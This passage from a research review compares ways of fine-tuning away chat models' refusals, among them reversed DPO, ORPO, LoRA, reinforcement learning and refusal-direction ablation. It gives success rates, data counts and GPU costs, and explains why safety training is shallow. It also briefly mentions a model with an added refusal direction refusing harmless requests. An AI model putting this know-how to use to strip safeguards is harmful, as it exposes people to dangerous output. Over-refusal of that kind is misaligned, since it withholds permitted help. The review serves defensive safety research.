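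There are three problems with treating this as the cause, though. First, the experimenters picked β after seeing how each run turned out, so the larger value for Llama may be a consequence of its resistance. If a smaller β had produced a compliant and still competent Llama model, they would presumably have selected it. Second, the search included smaller values of β, and in the published curves the attack success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model never gets much above 30% at any setting. The untouched model's rate, pooled over all four test sets, is about 26%. Third, the harmful answer was preferred in every comparison in these data, so the formula's end point doesn't apply, and β affected only how the model changed during a run of fixed length.

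The gap may therefore come more from the models than from the setting. Yi and colleagues looked for such differences and found two. The first was in perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The smaller Baichuan model had a much lower perplexity on the harmful answers than the other three models, so it was already more likely to write something like them. That could matter a good deal for DPO in particular. When training makes the refusal less likely, other answers become more likely, and a harmful answer that was already fairly plausible could gain much of that probability. This can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Baichuan model did not share the low perplexity and reversed DPO still took it to 59%.

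The models also differ in which parts of the network respond most to the harmful answers. The gradient was largest in the early processing layers in Llama2-Chat and in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers before any processing starts, in Baichuan2-Chat. The experimenters take this as a sign that Baichuan's safety training works more at the level of individual words, and they suggest it as a lead for further research. The evidence is a correlation across two model families that also differ in many other ways.

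Whatever the cause, Llama2-Chat also resisted methods other than DPO. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations raised the smaller Baichuan model's AdvBench rate to as much as 32%, but left both Llama models below 2%. Hand-written jailbreak prompts worked well on Baichuan2-Chat and poorly on Llama2-Chat. Llama2-Chat did not resist training that had it directly imitate harmful answers.

### Six methods on four later models

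Zhang and colleagues tested DPO and ORPO alongside four supervised methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 9B (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) and Gemma 2 9B (from Google DeepMind), all chat models released in 2024. The supervised methods were LoRA; QLoRA, which runs LoRA on a compressed copy of the model; AdaLoRA, which gives larger corrections to more important matrices; and IA3, which trains only a few numbers that rescale signals inside the network. In a follow-up they added supervised fine-tuning of all the model's weights.

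The table gives the share of their 1,900 test questions that drew a reply judged unsafe, rounded to whole percentages.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GLM-4 | Gemma 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 35 | 53 | 25 | 2 | 29 |
| IA3 | 52 | 56 | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| Reversed DPO | 41 | 60 | 43 | 23 | 42 |
| AdaLoRA | 76 | 73 | 49 | 2 | 50 |
| QLoRA | 68 | 76 | 64 | 11 | 55 |
| LoRA | 74 | 78 | 75 | 9 | 59 |
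| Supervised, all weights | 74 | 79 | 80 | 51 | 71 |
| Reversed ORPO | 76 | 77 | 69 | 80 | 75 |

ORPO has the highest average, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most effective method, but its lead comes entirely from Gemma 2. On each of the other three models, at least one supervised method scored higher than ORPO, though only slightly on Llama 3.1. Across those three models, supervised training of all weights averaged 78%, LoRA 76% and ORPO 74%. Gaps of a few points are too small to rank the methods, because the judges agree imperfectly with human annotators. ORPO therefore matches good supervised fine-tuning on the three models whose refusals are easy to remove, and does much better on Gemma 2, whose refusals are harder to remove.

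Before fine-tuning, Gemma 2 answered about 2% of the questions unsafely, far fewer than the other models. None of the four lightweight supervised methods raised this above 11%. ORPO raised it to 80%, virtually tied with GLM-4 under full supervised training for the highest figure in the table. Zhang and colleagues describe ORPO as the only method that proved effective on Gemma 2, which is true of the original six methods. But supervised training of all the weights reached 51%, and a model that answers half of such questions has lost most of its safety training.

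In this follow-up, ORPO did better on Gemma 2 than full supervised fine-tuning while training less than 1% as many parameters. It also did better than the other LoRA-based runs, including DPO, with a LoRA correction of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the number of parameters trained, at least for a model with strong refusals.

The methods ranked in the same order with a second set of attack data, but their averages were lower, at 61% for ORPO, 48% for LoRA and 47% for QLoRA. Only ORPO had much effect on Gemma 2, raising its figure from 2% to 54%.

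### Second tier, or largely ineffective?

Zhang and colleagues describe DPO's results inconsistently. In their main findings, they put it in a "second tier" with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, with average scores from 0.48 to 0.59. In their study of dataset size, they call DPO and IA3 "largely ineffective" regardless of the amount of data.

The paper's table supports the less flattering description, "largely ineffective". DPO's average is 0.42, below the range given for the tier. It raised the average by 13 points, compared with 7 for IA3 and 30 for LoRA, and added only 6 or 7 points on Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The description does understate DPO's effect on GLM-4, where it added 18 points, and on Gemma 2, where it reached 23%, more than any of the four lightweight supervised methods. A tenfold increase in Gemma 2's unsafe answers would worry anyone who had released it, though the model still refuses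 or evades most of the time.

The experimental set-up may account for some of DPO's weakness. Zhang and colleagues ran the supervised methods at the default settings of one software library and the preference methods at the defaults of another, without matching the size of the training steps. Unlike Yi and colleagues, they did not tune DPO to each model. The refusals in the data also came from sources other than the models under attack, so lowering their probability may have had little effect on the refusals those models actually write.

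None of this invalidates the comparison between DPO and ORPO, the cleanest in the study. Both used the same pairs, library, step size and kind of LoRA correction, and ORPO ended 33 points higher on average. Using the model's own refusals also didn't make reversed DPO effective on Llama2-Chat in the 2024 experiments. DPO is probably a weak attack on many models, but Baichuan2-Chat 7B shows that this isn't true of all of them.

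The preference methods preserved general ability. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores on four tests, covering factual knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. The untouched models averaged 74.7, the DPO models 75.7 and the ORPO models 73.6. LoRA lowered the average to 68.5, with Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 each losing almost nine points. Much of Llama 3.1's loss on the reading test came from formatting, since more than a fifth of its replies no longer followed the required format. DPO's score is weak evidence that the method preserves ability, since a model that has barely changed should keep its abilities. ORPO's result is more troubling for defenders, because ORPO removed most refusals while lowering the average by only about one point.

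### Refusal weakened, but no harmful answer built

ORPO succeeds on Gemma 2 where DPO mostly fails, and the obvious candidate explanation is ORPO's imitation term, which DPO lacks. Zhang and colleagues looked for this term's effect inside the network.

Zhang and colleagues gave one harmful request to the original Gemma 2 and to three attacked copies of it, and examined the models with a technique called the logit lens. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies that conversion to the output of earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the word the model is moving towards at each layer.

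In the untouched model, the readings from layers 27 to 42 were refusal words such as "apologize" and "sorry". They were much the same after LoRA training, consistent with LoRA's 9% result on this model. After DPO, words like "not" and "sure" replaced the apologies, so the model seemed to hesitate, but no harmful content appeared. After ORPO, the readings from layer 30 onwards were words for the harmful act itself.

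This matches the loss functions rather well. DPO had lowered the refusal and left the gap unfilled, which is the outcome that the third row of the three-category table in the previous section described in the abstract. ORPO's preference term pushed the refusal down and its imitation term put something specific in its place. Zhang and colleagues add a point about the data. The refusals in the pairs tend to follow a template and the harmful answers vary, which gives training one fixed pattern to push away from. A loss with no imitation term can satisfy itself by suppressing the template. (In the same study DPO was the best method for *restoring* refusals, where the data are more varied on both sides.)

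Zhang and colleagues write that ORPO "fundamentally reconfigures" the model's internal processing, but their evidence is weaker than that claim. They compare only one prompt on one model in detail, though they print the same kind of plot for the other models. The logit lens also shows only what a layer's output resembles, so an inactive refusal mechanism would look much like one that had been removed. Telling the two apart would require an experiment that intervenes on those layers. Their explanation of why DPO produces hesitation and ORPO produces answers is still plausible, and it is consistent with the success rates.

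### Supervised fine-tuning beside other ways to undo safety training

*Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) compared fine-tuning with two other methods. One was changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The other was model editing, which alters selected weights to replace particular responses. The paper did not test preference training, so its results show only how strong supervised fine-tuning is as an alternative.

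Their three models had been through different safety training, and before the attacks they answered very different shares of 50 harmful questions. Llama 2 7B, with both supervised safety training and RLHF, answered 2%. Beaver 7B, with RLHF only, answered 40%, and Mistral 7B, with supervised training only, answered 64%. The researchers ran each attack three times and averaged the results, a precaution not reported for the other two comparisons.

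Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective attack. With LoRA and the more harmful of the two main datasets, it brought the three models to 88%, 86% and 92%, nearly erasing a large difference in their starting safety. Changing the system prompt had no effect on Llama 2 and added at most 26 points to Mistral. Gong and colleagues also introduced a form of fine-tuning that uses no harmful answers and trains the model to represent harmful requests internally the way it represents harmless ones. This removed many of the refusals, but fewer than supervised fine-tuning did.

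LoRA and AdaLoRA were about as effective as retraining every weight. That agrees with the later results on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but other rankings don't carry over. IA3, which trains the fewest parameters of the three, raised Llama 2's success rate by 70 points in the experiments of Gong and colleagues, but raised Llama 3.1's by only 17 in those of Zhang and colleagues. On the weaker of Gong and colleagues' two main datasets, IA3 raised Llama 2's rate by just 11 points. A method's rank, including DPO's, therefore depends on the model, data and settings.

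### What the attack success rate leaves out

All these comparisons rest on a rate that a judge model computes, and the 2024 results show several ways for it to mislead.

The choice of questions affects the measured rates. The same judge gave the untouched Llama2-Chat 7B a success rate of 0.77% on AdvBench and 43.59% on another test set. The second set includes many requests for legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations, which nearly all the models answered readily. Yi and colleagues read a sample of the questions and found that the types with the highest success rates were also the less harmful ones. They instructed their judge to count any usable answer as a success when the request is not harmful, which raises the rate further. A large part of the 43.59% may therefore be ordinary helpfulness. Supervised training on harmful answers raised the rate on this set by 52 points,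 to 95.64%, compared with a rise of 97 points on AdvBench. The rise was smaller because the untouched model started higher.

The success rate also doesn't distinguish refusals from attempts that produced useless answers. The clearest example is the plain Llama 2 7B, which had no chat or safety training but had a success rate of only 38% on AdvBench. Yi and colleagues attribute many of its failures to not following instructions properly. After supervised training on harmful answers, its success rate rose to 81%. Treating the original model's 62% failure rate as a refusal rate would be a mistake, as it would be for the damaged 13-billion-parameter Llama model after reversed DPO.

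The effect of fine-tuning also varies by topic, which average scores hide. Zhang and colleagues broke their scores down into ten categories and found that successfully attacked models ended up with similar profiles, however different they had been before. These models scored high on illegal activity, malware, physical harm and fraud, and low on legal opinions and health consultations. The profile changed with a different set of attack data. Scores for financial advice, for instance, rose with one dataset and hardly moved with the other, though both contained examples on the subject. The average after an attack therefore depends partly on how well the attack data match the test questions, and a defender can learn little from it about any one danger.

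Researchers usually add a test of general ability to guard against the case of a model that complies but has lost its wits. Gong and colleagues even merge the two into a single score,

$$\text{score} = \text{ASR}^{0.3} \times \text{accuracy}^{0.7},$$

where accuracy is the average on three tests of sentence completion, reading comprehension and elementary science. The weights are a choice, and these favour keeping the model competent over making it harmful. For Llama 2, fine-tuning with LoRA raised the score from about 24 to about 74, nearly all of it through the attack success rate.

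Such tests establish that the model can still read and reason, but not that its answers to harmful requests are any good. Yi and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring this by asking GPT-4 which of two harmful answers posed the greater risk to society, one from a fine-tuned model and one from a model under a jailbreak attack. GPT-4's explanations described the fine-tuned models' answers as more detailed and in-depth, and its choices agreed with those of two volunteers on 92% of 200 pairs. But GPT-4 compared the answers by how specific and applicable they looked, so confident, detailed instructions could do well even if they were wrong.

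### Compliance against competence

In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) separated the question of whether a model stops refusing from the question of how much more its user can then get done. They studied computer security, where the work can be scored. They gave small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing insecure code, 20 general tasks, and 10 requests for misuse that the models should refuse. They scored the defensive work from 0 to 1 and counted a response to a misuse request as "unsafe compliance" if the model did not refuse and wrote something procedural.

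One intervention subtracts the component most associated with refusing from the model's internal activity as it runs. Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 to 14 of the 30 replies from the three models combined. The security score rose from 0.46 to 0.50. On four separate code-repair tasks with automated tests, the pass rate stayed at 25%. In these results, compliance increased far more than competence, so reporting compliance alone would have given an alarming and incomplete account.

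The comparison is less direct than it looks, because compliance was measured on misuse requests and competence on defensive tasks. Nobody graded the quality of the 14 unsafe replies. The untouched models refused only 17% of the defensive tasks, so most of their low score came from doing the work badly. Removing refusals cannot fix that, at least in models this small. A larger model that knows more about the tasks it refuses might gain much more. A random change to the models' internal activity gave a security score of 0.47, which leaves only 0.03 that could be due to removing refusal in particular.

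Fine-tuning gave the opposite pattern. LoRA training on examples of legitimate security work raised the security score to 0.87, removed all refusals of defensive tasks, and left unsafe compliance at 0.13. The models had learned to do the tasks without becoming much more willing to help with misuse. Training on harmless general examples alone raised unsafe compliance to 0.30 and the security score only to 0.50. So compliance and competence can each rise with little change in the other, depending largely on the training data.

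Isaac and Gervais used ten misuse requests, a rule-based scorer and synthetic training data, so their exact figures deserve little weight. They limit their claims to the models and tasks they tested, and they did not study preference training. An equivalent test of reversed DPO and ORPO would grade the harmful answers for correctness before and after training, and would count refusals and failed attempts separately. Yi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did not grade answers this way. They measured how often an attacked model gives an answer that a judge accepts as harmful, which leaves the competence of those answers largely unmeasured.

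## How much data and compute does it need?

Removing a chat model's refusals can take very little data and compute, but published figures measure different things. It requires training examples (usually including some harmful text), training steps, and hardware. Most papers report one or two of these. Researchers who report success with ten examples may have run hundreds of steps, and a price of two dollars may leave out the work of preparing the data.

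A training step is one update of the model's weights, computed from a small batch of examples. With 100 examples in batches of ten, one pass through the data takes ten steps, and thirty passes take 300. A training run can be long even with a tiny dataset, because the trainer can reuse the examples.

Hosting companies can set a minimum number of training examples and screen uploads for harmful text. A developer that releases weights can only try to build a model whose safety training takes more fine-tuning steps to remove.

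### From 13 examples to 390

Zhang and colleagues compared their methods by repeating the training with between one and 30 examples from each of 13 categories of harmful questions. The full attack dataset had 390 questions with answers, 30 per category.

Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA needed the fewest examples. One per category, 13 in all, significantly raised the share of unsafe replies on Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4. The paper is slightly inconsistent here, since its introduction lists only Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. Mistral had the weakest refusals to begin with, so it had the least room to get worse. The effect of LoRA became stable at about five examples per category, or 65 in total. On Gemma 2, LoRA had little effect at any dataset size.

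ORPO's effect grew more gradually with the number of pairs, and DPO stayed weak at every dataset size. All the methods levelled off before 390 examples, so too little data probably doesn't explain DPO's poor results, at least within the range tested.

The content of the examples matters more than their number. LoRA averaged 11 points less on the second attack dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, the 100 harmful examples from *Shadow Alignment*, than on the first. LoRA had become stable at 65 examples from the first dataset, so 100 should have been enough, and the difference more likely comes from the examples' content.

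The count of 13 also leaves out labour. Zhang and colleagues chose one suitable harmful answer per question from several candidates and checked the results, all by hand. Preference training also needs a refusal for each question, but the model under attack can supply those.

### Other published counts

Other supervised results are of the same order of magnitude. In 2023, Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each used 100 or fewer harmful examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that a few dozen examples can remove refusal. With 100, refusal was near zero on all six models they tested, from four families.

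Larger models have not needed noticeably more data. In *TamperBench*, a benchmark of attacks on open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B on 64 harmful examples. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen model. They call these experiments preliminary.

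The smallest count for preference training is ten pairs. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, which Yoon, Jeung and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reported that ten innocuous preference pairs weakened refusal in hosted models at a cost of at most a few dollars. The DPO curves of Zhang and colleagues were flat, but they are better read as the behaviour of one untuned configuration on four open models than as a lower limit on the data DPO needs elsewhere. The two studies also used different models and data.

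Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026, *GRP-Obliteration*) tested reinforcement learning on fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and found that a single prompt was enough to remove safety training while largely preserving the models' abilities. The number of prompts is an especially poor measure of computation in reinforcement learning, because the model generally writes and learns from many answers to the same prompt.

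Supervised training can also work without harmful examples. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including closed models from the Gemini and GPT families.

| Method | Models | Year | Examples | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference training** | | | | | |
| ORPO | Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4, Gemma 2 | 2026 | 13 to 390 harmful | Effect grew gradually, highest at the end | Zhang and colleagues |
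| DPO | The same four | 2026 | 13 to 390 harmful | Weak at every size | Zhang and colleagues |
| DPO | Hosted OpenAI models | 2026 | 10 harmless | Refusal weakened | Yoon and colleagues |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | | | | | |
| Supervised | Llama 2 chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 100 or fewer harmful | Most safety behaviour removed | Qi and colleagues |
| Supervised, all weights | Eight open models | 2023 | 100 harmful | Similar | Yang and colleagues |
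| LoRA | Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 | 2026 | 13 harmful | Significant rise in unsafe replies | Zhang and colleagues |
| LoRA | Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 32B | 2026 | 64 harmful | Scores of 0.93 and 0.86 out of 1 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Supervised | 16 open and closed models | 2026 | 1,000 harmless | Safety scores fell substantially | Guo and colleagues |
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | | | |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 models, 7 to 20 billion parameters | 2026 | 1 prompt | Safety training removed | Russinovich and colleagues |

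### How much of the data has to be harmful?

Harmful answers are harder to obtain than ordinary question-and-answer data, which is available in bulk, because somebody has to find or produce them. A hosting company can also screen uploads for harmful text, so an attack that needs it may be caught.

The supervised results suggest that harmless examples can substitute for harmful ones if more of them are used. Thirteen harmful examples did considerable damage in one study, while another used 1,000 harmless ones, about 77 times as many. That is still a small dataset by the standards of commercial fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures.

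Harmless data chosen for an ordinary purpose does much less damage than a malicious attack. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmless data, the model's average score for harmful replies was 0.35, against 0.85 across the malicious attacks. A customer who trains a model on insurance claims may weaken its refusals without coming close to removing them. The results with ten harmless pairs and with 1,000 harmless examples are more worrying for hosting companies, because the uploads contained nothing harmful and the models still refused less. Screening the data therefore can't be the only check. OpenAI also tests the finished model, which doesn't depend on recognising anything in the upload.

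### Steps and time

Researchers who build tamper-resistant models usually measure resistance by how many steps of training on harmful data it takes to break the safeguards. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. With batches of ten, 300 steps process 3,000 examples, counting repeats, which is thirty passes through a dataset of 100.

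The time per training step depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues found that the supervised methods were generally fastest. ORPO took slightly longer, and DPO took much longer than ORPO. Most of the difference comes from the loss functions. Supervised fine-tuning processes one answer per prompt, while ORPO and DPO process two. DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities for each answer, which means running the network again without the changes from training.

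The preference methods needed less memory than the supervised ones, apart from QLoRA. DPO compares two models, but with LoRA it doesn't need to store a second copy. The original weights stay frozen, so the software can get the reference model by switching off the correction. Zhang and colleagues also ran the two groups of methods with different software, which may account for some of the difference in memory.

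### Why low-rank training keeps the bill small

The rental bill for a training run is

$$\text{cost} = \text{number of GPUs} \times \text{hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour},$$

where a GPU is the type of processor that trains and runs these models. LoRA mainly reduces the first factor, and a small dataset reduces the second.

The number of GPUs depends largely on memory. Someone who trains every weight of a model has to store more than the weights. For each one, the usual training software also keeps a gradient, which gives the direction of the next change, and two running averages of past gradients. That makes four numbers per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per number, the total is

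$$70 \text{ billion} \times 4 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 560 \text{ GB},$$

far more than a single GPU of the kind people ordinarily rent can hold.

With LoRA, the software needs the extra numbers only for the small correction, which in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had less than 1% as many parameters as the model. It can also store the frozen weights at lower precision, a technique called quantization. At one byte each, 70 billion frozen weights take 70 GB. A correction of 700 million parameters, or 1%, adds 5.6 GB if each parameter again needs four two-byte values. The total is about 76 GB, plus working memory for the examples.

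This agrees with the first well-known result at this scale. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and put the memory requirement at 70 to 80 GB with 8-bit weights and at least 35 GB with 4-bit weights. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests in their own test set, and the retrained model refused five. Its scores on two general tests each rose by 0.01, so the retraining did no visible harm to its abilities.

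LoRA reduces memory use much more than training time, because every example still has to pass through the whole network, including the frozen weights. Runs are short because there are few examples and because the model stops refusing early in training, for reasons related to how safety training changes a model.

*Badllama 3* (2024) roughly estimates that the computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Standard fine-tuning methods took five minutes on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 45 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. The smaller model could also be retrained in half an hour on a free cloud service.

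| Method | Models | Year | Reported cost | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference training** | | | | | |
| DPO | Hosted OpenAI models | 2026 | A few dollars at most | One job on one model | Yoon and colleagues |
| **Other fine-tuning** | | | | | |
| Supervised, LoRA | Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B, Mixtral | 2023 | Under $200 | Generating the data and renting one GPU | Lermen and colleagues |
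| Standard fine-tuning | Llama 3 70B | 2024 | Under $2.50 | 45 minutes of GPU time | *Badllama 3* |
| Standard fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Under $0.50 | 5 minutes of GPU time | *Badllama 3* |

The $200 budget from 2023 covered several models and the production of training data, while the $2.50 price from 2024 is for GPU time on one model. Computing did get cheaper, but by less than the eightyfold difference between these figures suggests.

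With open weights, only the first person to remove a model's safety training needs even this much data and compute. The LoRA correction in *Badllama 3* is a file of under 100 MB that anyone else can download and add to their own copy of the same model.

### Resistant models and uncounted runs

Thirteen examples, or $2.50, are not enough to remove the refusals from every model, and Gemma 2 is the clearest counterexample. LoRA's curve on Gemma 2 flattened at a low level before 390 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped. Gemma 2's strong initial refusals don't fully explain this, because supervised fine-tuning broke Llama 2, which had also started out very safe.

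Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but not Gemma 2. Every model, including five with added defences, gave way to at least one attack, with a worst-case score above 0.74.

They also searched much more thoroughly than most. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different training settings and reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. A full search across nine attacks and 21 models takes 7,560 runs. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but someone who made a single attempt would probably get a less harmful result than the most harmful of 40, partly because the top result among many noisy ones is usually a lucky one.

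If each of the 40 runs in a search costs $2.50, the upper figure from *Badllama 3* for a 70-billion-parameter model, the search costs $100, plus the cost of testing 40 models. The $100 is forty times the advertised price, but a private individual could still afford it. Runs left out of the reported cost matter more for judging how reliable an attack is than for judging whether someone can afford it. They also matter to a developer who wants an accurate estimate before release, because the developer has to pay for the search too.

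The limit on lost ability also changes the results. Without it, the search produced a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters that scored as highly harmful, but its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, and it lost most of what would make its answers useful. The sample size reported by a study with no such limit could therefore be the number of examples needed to damage a model in this way.

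Publication bias lowers the numbers further. Researchers tend to report the smallest dataset that worked, and several put that number in the title, while failed runs with small datasets are rarely published. Zhang and colleagues are unusual in having published the flat curves for DPO and IA3 beside the successes, and it is hard to know how many similar curves went unpublished. Studies also measure success differently. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, Zhang and colleagues counted unsafe replies, and Hossain and colleagues graded quality, so a dataset that suffices by one measure may fall short by another.

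The published numbers for reversed preference training may instead understate its effect. TamperBench includes no preference training among its nine attacks, and Zhang and colleagues ran ORPO without tuning it. So the supervised figures include the best of 40 tries, while the ORPO figures come from something closer to a first try. A search of the same size might show that ORPO needs fewer pairs than the gradual curve suggests, or that DPO can work better on the models where it looked weak.

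## Why is refusal so cheap to undo?

Safety training seems to add rather little to a model, and most explanations of why refusals are easy to remove start from there. According to the offset account, a model learns harmful material during pretraining and keeps it, and safety training then adds a small shift that steers the model towards refusing certain requests. Removing the refusals only requires cancelling this shift, and a few dozen examples may be enough because the model has nothing new to learn.

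If this account is right, the harmful capability should still be detectable inside a safety-trained model, the change safety training made should look small when researchers measure it directly, and cancelling that change should roughly restore the model's earlier behaviour. Researchers have tested parts of this account in several ways since 2024. Most of the work concerns safety training in general, only one line of it studies DPO, and the main experiments did not use reversed pairs.

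### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

The word "offset" comes from an experiment in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text, then compared the weights before and after. GPT-2 medium is a 2019 model with about 350 million parameters and no chat training. It never refuses anything, so the experiment is about avoiding toxic language and is only an analogy for refusal.

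Each layer of the model contains 4,096 units, often called neurons. Unit $i$ has a trigger $k_i$ and an output $v_i$, both lists of numbers. When the model's internal state is $x$, the units together add

$$\sum_i a(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

to it, where $a$ is a function that stays near zero unless the state matches the trigger. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 560,000 labelled comments to find the pattern in the model's state that goes with toxic text, and then looked for units whose outputs resembled it. They found a number of units that made insults and obscenities more probable. Subtracting a single toxic pattern from the model's state lowered its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305.

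DPO lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the weights. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, was above 0.99 everywhere, and the toxic units still had practically the same triggers and outputs. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the state that reached these units, so it no longer matched their triggers. When the experimenters made seven of those triggers more sensitive, without any retraining, the toxicity score went back to 0.458. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed at 23.3, so the edit did no visible harm to the model's general ability.

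Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and spread out because DPO penalises movement away from the reference model, but they did not test this. If they are right, the offset is partly a product of the training objective, since plain supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the idea that DPO mainly steers around a few toxic triggers. In several pretrained models, it set only the toxic units to the activity they had after DPO and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of DPO's effect therefore came through other units, and the idea is incomplete. Still, the toxic units in GPT-2 survived the training and the seven-trigger edit brought the old behaviour back, and the offset account relies on those two facts.

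Editing the triggers is very different from reversed preference training. The experimenters knew where to look, whereas gradient descent on reversed pairs has to find a suitable change from the loss alone.

### A few words deep

In a chat model, the shift seems to affect mostly the opening words of the reply. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues sent 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and the first-generation Gemma 7B. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

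Researchers tested pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which have no safety training, by starting each reply with a short refusal phrase. This cut the share of test requests that Llama 2 answered harmfully from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording of the phrase. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had learned from ordinary text what usually follows "I apologize, but I cannot". A developer can therefore get most of the effect of safety training by making such an opening probable.

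Real safety training appears to take this shortcut. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared each chat model's next-token predictions with those of its pretrained version at each position in a harmful answer. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would. As the researchers supplied more of the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

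They attribute the shallowness to the training data. People who write examples for supervised training do not naturally write replies that begin to help and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own replies, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening to recover from.

Fine-tuning removes the shift in the same place, the first few tokens. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to imitate 100 harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were largest on those tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

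They did not examine DPO this way, but its loss also allows a shallow solution. Suppose the model gives the first token of its refusal a probability of 0.99 and the first token of a harmful answer 0.01, and that reversed training swaps these two numbers but leaves the probability of every later token in both answers unchanged. Each log-probability moves by $\log 99$, about 4.6, so the log-odds move by 9.2. With $\beta = 1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.0001, which leaves training almost nothing to improve. The same arithmetic applies to the original safety pair, with the shift reversed. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is only 0.92 and the loss 0.34, so training would keep changing the later tokens as well.

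Newer models show a similar dependence on the opening words of a reply. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until it answered none of the 330 requests harmfully, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. After this fine-tuning, a version trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples answered 59.6% of the requests harmfully. Beginning its replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate to 2.1%, so the model could still finish a refusal but had mostly lost the tendency to start one. For a version trained on only 256 extra safety examples, the same change lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words don't fully explain the harmful replies.

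### One direction or several?

Researchers have also looked for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt. At each token, these form a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, and the activations can contain more or less of it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction that largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

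Some of the developers had used preference training and others supervised fine-tuning, so the finding is about safety training in general. It also covers much larger models than the GPT-2 experiment. However, the models date from 2023 and early 2024, before Gemma 2.

If a behaviour depends mostly on one direction out of thousands, training may not need to change much to suppress it. This would fit Isaac and Gervais's finding that removing a refusal component raised compliance far more than competence.

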